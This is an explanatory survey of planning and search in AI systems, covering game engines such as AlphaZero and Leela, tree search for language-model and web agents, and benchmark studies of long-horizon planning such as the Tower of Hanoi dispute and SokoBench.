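Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods. Without search, both programs choose the move that leads to the position with the best value estimate. With search, they run 400 simulations per move, which adds 478 Elo points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. A player rated 440 points above an opponent should score about 93%. Without search, a program can beat nearly every human but still lose heavily to the same network with search.

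The transformer also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. Stockfish's ratings gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. With no basis for choosing the faster one and no record of its plan, the transformer could start one winning line and switch to another on the next move. Some of these games ended in draws or even losses. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose whenever the five best moves all looked at least 99% certain to win, so the transformer had a little help from search.

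### Plans inside networks

A network that doesn't run a search program might still look ahead in its internal calculations. Researchers check for this with probes and interventions. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict something, such as a future move, from the network's internal numbers (its activations). If the probe works on new positions, the information is present, though the network may not be using it. The decoders for OpenAI Five were probes. In an *intervention*, researchers change some activations and check whether the output changes as expected, which is better evidence that the network relies on them.

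In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used probes and interventions to study the network that suggests moves for the chess engine Leela, with Leela's tree search switched off. Their probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. When they replaced the activations at individual squares of the board, Leela's choice of move was unusually sensitive to changes at the squares where pieces would land later in the best line of play. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

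For these results, the researchers chose positions that were hard to judge without looking ahead and had a single best line, so Leela may look ahead less in ordinary positions. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varied a lot from position to position.

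A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that Leela's network seems to solve partway through its calculation before choosing a different move. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to see whether the lookahead had failed, and concluded that learned preferences for certain kinds of moves had overridden it.

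Sokoban gives clearer evidence of whole plans. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares and can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no world model and no search program. A probe of the network's activations predicted, for each square, the direction a box would later move from it. Together, these directions form a route for each box, which is most of what is needed to solve the puzzle. Altering the activations so that the probe gave a different direction tended to change how the boxes moved.

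The network also revises its plan as it runs. In one puzzle, the probe first showed a box going down and right, but the network later changed this. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that such plans improve step by step. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), the network solves 4.7% more puzzles if it sees the opening position ten times before its first move, which gives it extra time to calculate. Nobody found a mechanism for comparing several complete plans, as tree search does. The lookahead is also hard to express as a number of moves, because the probes recover a route and not a fixed distance into the future.

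### Hidden information

Both players can see the whole board in chess and Go, but in card games some of the cards are hidden. A program could search each possible arrangement of the hidden cards as if all the cards were face up and average the results, but this obvious way to adapt search leads to bad moves.

In a simple example, £100 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the player can take £60 and leave, or give up the £60 and open one door. A program that analyses each possible location separately calculates that it can win £100 in both cases by opening the correct door. It therefore values playing on at £100, although the average win is only £50. The calculation wrongly assumes that the program can act differently in two situations that it can't tell apart. Researchers call this mistake strategy fusion, and searching further ahead in each situation doesn't correct it.

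Poker adds the problem that a single hand can't be judged separately from the rest of the player's strategy. If a player only makes large bets with strong cards, opponents will learn to fold, so the value of a large bet depends on how often the player makes the same bet with weak cards. Libratus and DeepStack, two programs that beat professionals at two-player poker, dealt with this by planning for all the hands a player might hold, not only the actual one. Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that MuZero was not designed for games with hidden information.

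Planning for every possible hand is feasible in two-player poker because each player has only two private cards. In the board game Stratego, each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, which allows far too many possible arrangements to plan for each one. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) reached the top three on a popular Stratego website without searching during play. It used a hard-to-exploit strategy that it had learned through self-play.

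### Negotiation

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate privately before each turn, then reveal their moves at the same time, and promises are not binding. A program that has only played Diplomacy against copies of itself may learn conventions that human allies don't share. The same kind of training can produce a very good chess program, because a strong chess move is strong against anyone.

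Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model with a planner. The planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict each player's likely moves, then chose a move based on those predictions. The language model then wrote messages to match the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

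Cicero's planner searched only the coming turn and used a value estimate for everything after it. Its success is therefore better evidence that it could predict people over a short period than that it could plan a long campaign. Cicero also depended on a large collection of human games and on fixed rules about which moves were possible. In contrast, a conference organiser negotiating with a hotel can be offered terms she has never considered.

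### Opponents outside the training data

Even in Go, superhuman programs can fail badly against an opponent that plays strangely. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they were not good at Go in general. The best-known attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounds it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved.

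The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. KataGo has the exact rules built in, so the fault must be in its evaluation of unfamiliar positions, and its search didn't go far enough in the right direction to correct the error.

Wang and colleagues reported that extra training against the attack did not remove the basic weakness. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-built positions resembling the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. A system with a high average success rate, even a superhuman one, can therefore still fail against someone who is looking for its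 mistakes.

### The conditions that game search relies on

Tree search works best under five conditions, and a job such as organising a conference meets none of them fully.

- *Exact rules.* AlphaZero used the rules to generate every position in its tree and to recognise when a game was over. The organiser has no rule that tells her how a caterer will respond to a late change.
- *A clear final score.* Every game of chess is a win, a draw or a loss, so each one gives the program an undisputed correction to its value estimates.
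- *Few actions.* A chess player has about 30 choices. If an email has 50 words and each could be any of 1,000, there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible emails, although most of them are nonsense.
- *Visible state.* A chess program can see the whole board, but the organiser can't see that her main speaker is about to accept another invitation.
- *Free retries.* AlphaZero could lose millions of practice games at no cost beyond electricity and time, and it could try a move in its search and take it back. The organiser gets one conference, and the hotel keeps her deposit.

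## Attempts to use game-style search in real tasks

Researchers have tried tree search on many tasks that lack some of the conditions found in games: exact rules, a clear final score, few actions, a visible state and retries without consequences. Usually a language model suggests actions, and the same model or another one judges them. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of this work, cites attempts at translation, chip design and automated machine learning. The most informative experiments involve mathematics, database queries and websites.

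### Searching through text at DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to improve its reasoning model R1 using a method similar to the one AlphaZero used to learn chess. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model broke its answers into smaller parts, and Monte Carlo tree search explored different ways to continue, guided by a value model trained beforehand. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle, but it gave up on this approach.

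One obstacle was the number of possible texts. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically chooses each one from a vocabulary of about 100,000, so there are more possible sequences of three tokens than of ten half-moves in chess. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but the model could then get stuck on an answer that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, these attempts came early in the work on R1.

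The other reason was that the value model was hard to train. DeepSeek could check the final answers to many of its problems, but the value model had to score unfinished answers too. Since the value model guides every step of the search, its errors also affect the answers that both models train on next. DeepSeek concluded that search can help a model answer questions if a good value model already exists, but that getting a model to improve itself repeatedly through search remains a major challenge. It trained R1 by rewarding complete answers instead.

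### How accurate the judge has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how good the judge must be before tree search is worthwhile. A language model wrote database queries, and short programs that solved school maths problems. The researchers compared three ways of using a judge's scores:

- *Re-ranking* generates five complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score.
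- *Iterative correction* takes the best answer and asks the model to revise it, for up to ten rounds.
- *Tree search* builds an answer one line or clause at a time. It completes each unfinished answer in several ways and scores the results.

The researchers controlled the judge's accuracy by giving it the correct answers and then reversing its scores at a chosen rate. When the judge was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to beat them. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the simpler methods.

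Tree search probably needs a better judge because it relies on the judge so often. The search gives each unfinished answer the highest score among its completions, so one overrated completion can misdirect the search.

Most of the real judges fell short. When GPT-4 Turbo scored a correct and an incorrect maths program, it gave the correct one the higher score 93.8% of the time. On two sets of database queries, its accuracy was about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. CodeLlama-13B, which generated the answers, was 62% accurate on maths and between 49% and 58% on the queries. Judges became more accurate when they were given the results of running the code, by up to 30 percentage points on the queries. Even then, tree search performed almost no better than re-ranking.

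These models date from 2023, and newer ones may well pass 90% on the same problems. The threshold comes from short tasks with definite answers, so it could be different for a business plan, and would probably be higher if the plan has many more steps.

Even with a perfect judge, tree search did not outperform iterative correction on the harder set of queries. It got 29.3% right, compared with 32.7% for iterative correction, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues examined 25 queries that only iterative correction had solved. In 12 of them, tree search had chosen the wrong branch from several with the same score. Every branch scores zero until the search finds at least one correct completion, so the scores can't guide the search before then.

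### Web agents that can go back

An agent on a website can click a link, see the real result and go back if it doesn't help. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. The agent, based on GPT-4o, sampled 20 suggestions for its next action and explored the five most common. GPT-4o scored each page 20 separate times, giving 1 if the task looked complete, 0.5 if the agent seemed on track and 0 otherwise. The search always continued from the page with the highest average score.

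Search raised the agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks that involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. Humans succeed on 89% of VisualWebArena tasks and 78% of WebArena tasks. Better presentation of the pages helped more than search did. AgentOccam, an agent without tree search, had already reached 43.1% on WebArena that way.

Most of the benefit came from the first two steps of lookahead. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 32.0% with a depth of one, 35.0% with a depth of two and 37.0% with a depth of five. A judge that always knew whether the task was complete raised success at depth five to only 43.5%, so better judging alone would not have been enough. The agent could take at most five actions, too few for many of the harder tasks, and it may never have considered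 the right actions.

On the same 200 tasks, re-ranking complete attempts levelled off at about 30%, well below tree search. This seems to conflict with the results on database queries, but here tree search could abandon a bad path as soon as it reached the wrong page.

Search could require up to 20 times as many calls to the language model. Returning to an earlier state was also awkward, because the browser's back button can lose text that the agent has typed. Koh and colleagues therefore reset the whole website and repeated the earlier actions each time. An agent cannot reset a real shop after placing an order, and they acknowledge that a practical system would have to exclude such actions from its search.

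### Simulating pages instead of visiting them

A web agent can avoid placing unwanted orders by predicting what a click would do. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, which uses a language model as its world model. For each promising action, the model writes a short description of how the page would change, and GPT-4o scores the result. The agent takes the highest-scoring action, looks at the real page and plans again.

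| Method | Success on VisualWebArena | Success on Online-Mind2Web | Success on Mind2Web-Live | Time per shopping task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% | 88 seconds |
| Tree search | 26.2% | – | – | 786 seconds |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 179 seconds |

The VisualWebArena figures come from a subset of 233 tasks, so tree search was ahead by about six tasks. It also took more than four times as long on the shopping site. The other two tests use real websites, which the researchers couldn't reset, so tree search wasn't possible. Each of these tests has only about 100 tasks, so the size of the gains on them is uncertain.

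The simulation seems to matter, because most of the improvement disappeared when Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the actions without predicting their effects. But WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. With two or three steps, it still beat the agent without lookahead, but by less. The model tended to invent useful next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, such as a filter that would finish the task. After a few such steps, every option appeared to lead to a good outcome, so the scores could no longer distinguish between them.

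Gu and colleagues also trained a much smaller world model on 3.1 million web interactions. It did nearly as well as GPT-4o on all three tests, so a simulator of this kind doesn't have to be a large general-purpose model.

### Searching around irreversible actions

Some tasks require an irreversible action, such as submitting a form. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) tries to postpone these actions until the search justifies them. Its agent treats links as safe and most buttons as risky. After each action, it checks whether the browser only fetched information or also sent changes to the website. If something has changed, the agent discards all the earlier pages in its search tree and starts a new tree from the current page.

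WebOperator also tests whether it can return to an earlier page before doing so in the main browser tab. It repeats the old steps in a second tab and compares each page with a saved copy. If they don't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged. On a site that changes constantly, this check may fail every time, and the agent then has to continue from its current page.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 37.2% for the best earlier tree-search agent using the same model. However, ScribeAgent, which doesn't use tree search, had reached 53.0%. WebOperator backtracked at least once in about 40% of its successful runs.

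A test on 155 tasks separates the effects of the system's parts. The basic agent completed 74 tasks. Filtering out invalid actions and generating more varied suggestions raised this to 85 without search. Adding ordinary tree search lowered it to 80, while the complete system, which handles risk and backtracking carefully, completed 93. The differences are small, but in this test search helped only once the agent could tell which steps it could undo.

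WebOperator still classifies actions crudely. Only about 37% of the actions it flagged in advance turned out to change anything, and its later check can detect an unwanted order only after the agent has placed it. Nearly all these web results also rely on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they are better for comparing methods than for estimating what agents can do in late 2026.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning can plan

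Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, blame many failures on how language-model agents choose their actions. They model step-by-step reasoning as a *step-wise greedy policy*, which gives each available action a score in the current situation and takes the one with the highest score. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximises *û*(*s*, *a*) in state *s*, where *û* is the local score. They prove three propositions about it:

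1. *The loss from greedy choice has no upper limit.* Suppose action A scores higher than action B, but A leads nowhere and B leads to a prize one step later. The greedy policy misses the prize, however large it is.
2. *Keeping more candidates doesn't solve the problem.* Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial plans, say eight, and drops the rest. If nine bad first actions score higher than the good one, it drops the good one immediately.
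3. *A little lookahead can be enough.* In the first example, a planner that also considers the step after each action sees the prize and chooses B.

A planner that counts only the rewards of the next *k* steps in a task of *H* steps can lose at least ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋ times the largest single reward, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the task has 100 steps and the planner looks three steps ahead, it can lose at least 24 times the largest single reward.

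These are all worst cases, in which the local score contains no useful information about the future. If the score were an accurate value estimate, greedy choice would be the best possible policy. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer, for example, plays very well by choosing moves greedily. So the propositions don't show that a language model's local scores are bad enough to cause these failures, and experiments are needed to find out whether they are.

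The main experiments used knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent starts at the film, follows a link to the director, and then follows another to the birthplace. Each question came with part of the graph containing a route to the answer, so missing information never caused a failure. The first tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

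Wang and colleagues also looked for traps at the first step. They counted an action as a trap if it scored near the top locally but put the answer out of reach or much further away, and a better action was available. The following figures are averages over three sets of questions.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
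| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced a good first action, but all failed when the researchers forced a trap. The high trap rates for greedy choice and beam search result partly from the definition of a trap, which uses the same local score that those methods follow. The recovery rates are more informative, and even the best method recovered less than a third of the time.

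FLARE, the proposed remedy, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. A language model shortlists up to eight actions, and the program simulates 16 futures of up to three steps each. The model then compares whole futures instead of scoring single steps, and the program uses the results to update its estimates of how good the earlier actions were. The agent takes only the best first action, then plans again.

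On the set with the longest questions, FLARE averaged 71.8% correct across four models and two agent designs, compared with 59.8% for greedy choice. In one design, Llama 8B with FLARE matched GPT-4o with greedy choice, at about 58%. In the other, it scored 73.9%, compared with 68.6% for GPT-4o. FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question on average across the three sets. Without the shortlist, it needed 61,000 to reach similar accuracy. FLARE's remaining failures came more often from going in circles or stopping too early.

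The weak point of the argument is the claim that reasoning amounts to greedy choice. A reasoning model can look ahead without a search program by writing that going through the director leads to a dead end, then choosing another route before it acts. The graph experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which are not reasoning models.

In ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents control through text, FLARE completed 77.8% of tasks, while a basic agent that chose one action at a time completed 61.3%. But an agent trained by trial and error to think before acting completed 77.4%. Wang and colleagues classify that agent as having partial lookahead. Their evidence supports explicit lookahead for agents that judge one step at a time, but leaves it unclear how much a separate search would add to a good reasoning model. They also say that their graph tests, which have complete information and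 predictable actions, do not establish performance in open-ended settings.

### Search with an automatic checker

Search has worked very well outside games when a program can check the results. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with AlphaZero's methods to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Humans first translated the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them, far longer than the contestants had.

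Lean gives a proof-search program most of what a chess program has. It rejects invalid steps, shows what remains to be proved, confirms when the proof is finished and allows unlimited retries. The number of possible steps is still enormous, since a step can contain almost any mathematical expression. AlphaProof's success suggests that search can handle this many possible steps if a trained model proposes good ones and the checker never makes a mistake.

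Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for better programs. It keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to change them, tests the new versions automatically and builds on those that score well. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's 1969 method. Every candidate is a complete program with a measured score, so AlphaEvolve doesn't need to estimate the value of a half-finished one, which DeepSeek had found very hard.

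Researchers have also returned to tree search to train language models on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds up to 256 tokens at each step, within a total of 16,384, so a path has at most about 64 steps. In its tests of step lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer steps left fewer branches to explore and made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

A checker tests only what someone has managed to specify. If AlphaEvolve's tests measured speed but not correctness, a fast program that gave wrong answers would outscore a slower, correct one.

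### Planning a product launch

Suppose a small company asks an agent to plan the launch of a bicycle lamp. The agent can choose from 10 prices, 12 launch weeks and any combination of five advertising channels, which makes 3,840 plans. A computer could go through them all in seconds if it had a way to score them.

The agent has no exact rules for predicting how many people will buy the lamp at £39, or whether a rival will then cut its own price. A language model can predict these things much as WebDreamer predicts web pages. But WebDreamer's predictions became less useful at the second and third steps, which here are the rival's response and the shops' reaction to it. As with the conference halls, the plan that looks best out of 3,840 is likely to be one whose sales the model has overestimated.

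The final score is unclear too. A low price may increase sales in the first month but make it harder to charge more later, and the owners may disagree about which matters more. If they do, there is no agreed answer to check the agent's judge against, so nobody can say whether it is right 90% of the time. Other parts of the plan can be checked by a program. It can test thousands of delivery schedules for late parts and double-booked vans, so the agent can search those schedules as thoroughly as needed.

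The 3,840 plans also leave out most of the possible actions, such as rewriting the advert, offering a shop exclusive rights or delaying the launch to fix a weak clip. A shortlist like FLARE's keeps the search small, but if the clip is the real problem and fixing it isn't on the list, more simulation won't help. The agent also can't see much of the relevant state, such as a rival's plan to launch in the same week or an unreported delay at the factory.

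Finally, the company can't launch the same lamp twice to compare two prices. Like WebOperator, the agent can leave irreversible steps until late, for example by drafting the adverts and getting quotes before it orders 5,000 lamps. It could also suggest selling 200 lamps in two similar towns at different prices. This would replace some guesses with real sales figures before the large order, but it would also show rivals the lamp early.

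## Laboratory tests of planning in language models

Nobody knows the best way to bring a new bicycle lamp to market, or how far ahead an agent would have to look to find it. Puzzles with known shortest solutions, such as the Tower of Hanoi, avoid this problem. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Researchers can therefore make the task longer by adding discs, without changing the rules, and a short program can check every move.

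Many of these tests require a language model to write the whole plan before any step is carried out. The model can revise the plan while it reasons, but not once the steps are under way.

### From PlanBench to the planning competition

In 2022 Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. Its best-known task is Blocksworld, in which the model rearranges piles of blocks one block at a time. A disguised version keeps the rules but changes the words, so that picking up a block might be called "attack". Both versions are equally hard for a conventional planning program, which doesn't use the meanings of the words. Early language models did badly on the ordinary version and failed almost completely on the disguised one, and several researchers concluded that the models were matching familiar text rather than planning.

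PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The paper tested models on eight types of task from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban, parcel delivery and running a lift, with 45 newly generated tasks of each type. The models received a formal description of the objects, the possible actions, the starting state and the goal. They had one attempt and no tools, and any valid plan counted.

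For comparison, the researchers ran LAMA, a planning program that earlier studies had often used as a baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks. Each program had 30 minutes per task.

| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
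| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved only 14 fewer tasks when random strings replaced all the names. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight task types anyway, for instance identifying Sokoban from how boxes and squares relate. It may have remembered useful methods for these from its training, but recognition does not explain much of its success, because the drop was seven tasks both on those four types and on the four it never recognised.

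Results varied widely between types of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks that involved collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On tasks that involved coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16, while LAMA solved 34. The language models did especially well on tasks where the plan repeats the same pattern of actions. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift, but a lift can serve its passengers one at a time, so a very long plan may need little foresight.

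Conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. They also need far less computing power, typically solving a task within seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The models made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked their moves.

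The models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight discs and soon reached almost zero. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they started to write less, though they were well short of their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

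Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. A list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so a solution for 13 discs needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write. That limit can't directly explain failures at eight discs, which need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models also cut their answers short well before the limit, and cited one that stopped, noting that the full list would be too long.

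He also found a clear mistake in another puzzle, River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. They kept their conclusion because the models had mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

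When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials. Because the program is a standard textbook exercise, his result suggests that the models knew the method, but not that they could have worked out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

A better test of the output-limit explanation is to ask for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model has reached. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and it still struggled at around eight discs. Two copies of the model discussing the puzzle did worse, beginning to struggle with as few as four discs. They rarely broke the rules, but they often moved discs back and forth indefinitely.

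On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which took up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves lead to a solution. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, even in puzzles where moves are easy to count.

Apple's test found a real weakness in the models of early 2025 but didn't establish a fundamental limit. GPT-5 and the newer Gemini models have since written valid plans of more than 200 steps for the competition tasks. Those tasks are different puzzles, so these results don't show how many discs the newer models could manage.

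### When the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues explain the Tower of Hanoi results differently. The models began with many correct moves, so they probably knew the plan but made mistakes in carrying it out. In the word-adding test, where the researchers supplied the plan, GPT-5 completed about five times as many steps as Claude-4 Sonnet, which came second. Grok 4 was close behind Claude with 384 steps.

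A second version of the test helps explain why errors build up. The model receives one word per turn and answers with the running total, without writing any reasoning. Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

To test whether later turns are harder simply because the conversation is longer, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers, making them all correct or inserting a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun, so a record full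 of mistakes leads to more mistakes.

Reasoning before each answer removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because they worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the record helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

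The single-turn test is easier than a real plan in one respect. A model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position left by the previous moves. The ranking also dates from 2025.

### Corridors and crafted equipment

A reasoning model can fail at an even simpler puzzle. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box between them. The solution is to move in one direction the right number of times. They tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on corridors of 5 to 100 squares in four orientations.

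Accuracy fell sharply once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. Most wrong answers went in the right direction but had the wrong number of moves, and some put the player on the goal as if the box weren't there. In long corridors, the models often repeated the same piece of reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

The corridor offers no choices, so the task tests counting and execution length much more than lookahead depth. An early version of the paper described the result as a fundamental constraint on planning ahead. In the abstract of the journal version, Monti and colleagues more cautiously suggest that errors accumulate as the model writes its answer in a single pass.

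Monti and colleagues also connected GPT-5-mini to a conventional planning program. The model described the corridor in a formal language, and the program found the solution. This helped only modestly, because the descriptions often gave the wrong length, although only 7 of 320 attempts contained a syntax error. The model found vertical corridors harder than horizontal ones, perhaps because their maps contain many line breaks.

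Planning tools can help more when the hard part is choosing the moves. Monti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10–12% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles alone and about 43% with an external planner. On the later competition tasks, GPT-5 solved 15 of 45 Sokoban puzzles without tools. It received a formal description of each puzzle, so it didn't have to count characters on a map. This result and the valid plans of several hundred steps make it unlikely that 25 moves is a general limit on planning by language models.

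HeroBench tests long-range planning in a virtual world like that of a role-playing game. A model must choose equipment strong enough to defeat an enemy, work out which materials it needs and plan how to gather and combine them. The harder tasks need hundreds or thousands of actions, and the model must write the entire plan in advance. A simulator then runs it and measures how far the plan gets. Of the 25 models tested, those that reasoned before answering did much better than the others, but none solved the hardest tasks reliably.

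A plan in HeroBench can fail because the sword is too weak, because the player lacks the iron to make it, or because a step is out of order. The test therefore covers more of what planning involves than a corridor does, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model may have either failed to look far enough ahead or miscalculated.

### Where agents break down

Agents can observe the results of their actions, which might let them avoid some of these failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, gradually lengthened agents' tasks to find where the agents start to fail. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, a computer's operating system, databases and a simulated robot, and collected more than 3,100 attempts.

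As tasks got longer, success rates fell slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp drop came earliest for websites and the robot, while agents working with the operating system and databases coped with more added steps. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers lengthened the tasks in different ways. For the operating system and databases, they added steps within a task, such as permission checks. For websites and the robot, they joined separate tasks together, which lowers success rates even if the extra length causes no new problems. An agent that completes 60% of single tasks would complete only 36% of pairs and 22% of triples.

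The researchers used a language model to sort the failures into seven types:

- misreading the environment
- misunderstanding the instruction
- making a false assumption
- planning badly
- forgetting a requirement that is still in the context
- building on an earlier mistake
- losing information that no longer fits in memory.

One attempt could fail in several of these ways. For example, an agent might filter a shop's products to show only new ones, then add a refurbished one to its basket many pages later. The original instruction is still in its context but no longer affects what it does. Wang and colleagues consider planning errors especially damaging because these errors often come early and spoil the steps that follow.

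False assumptions, forgetting and memory limits made up 27.5% of the failures, and the other four types made up the rest. These shares are rough, because when two people classified the same 40 failures, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement with one human was higher, at 0.84, but that doesn't make the categories any clearer.

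Wang and colleagues argue that better models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and recommend checking plans during the task and reminding agents of important requirements. They tested only two models from 2025, one of them a smaller version of GPT-5, which is too few to establish that better models won't be enough. Stronger models may fail later and for different reasons. The recommendations are sensible either way, since reminding an agent of a requirement takes very little effort.

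### Games with undisclosed rules

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games that, unlike the puzzles above, come without instructions. The player has to try actions, work out what they do and discover what counts as winning, so building a world model is part of the task. Humans can solve all of the games. The best AI model at release scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

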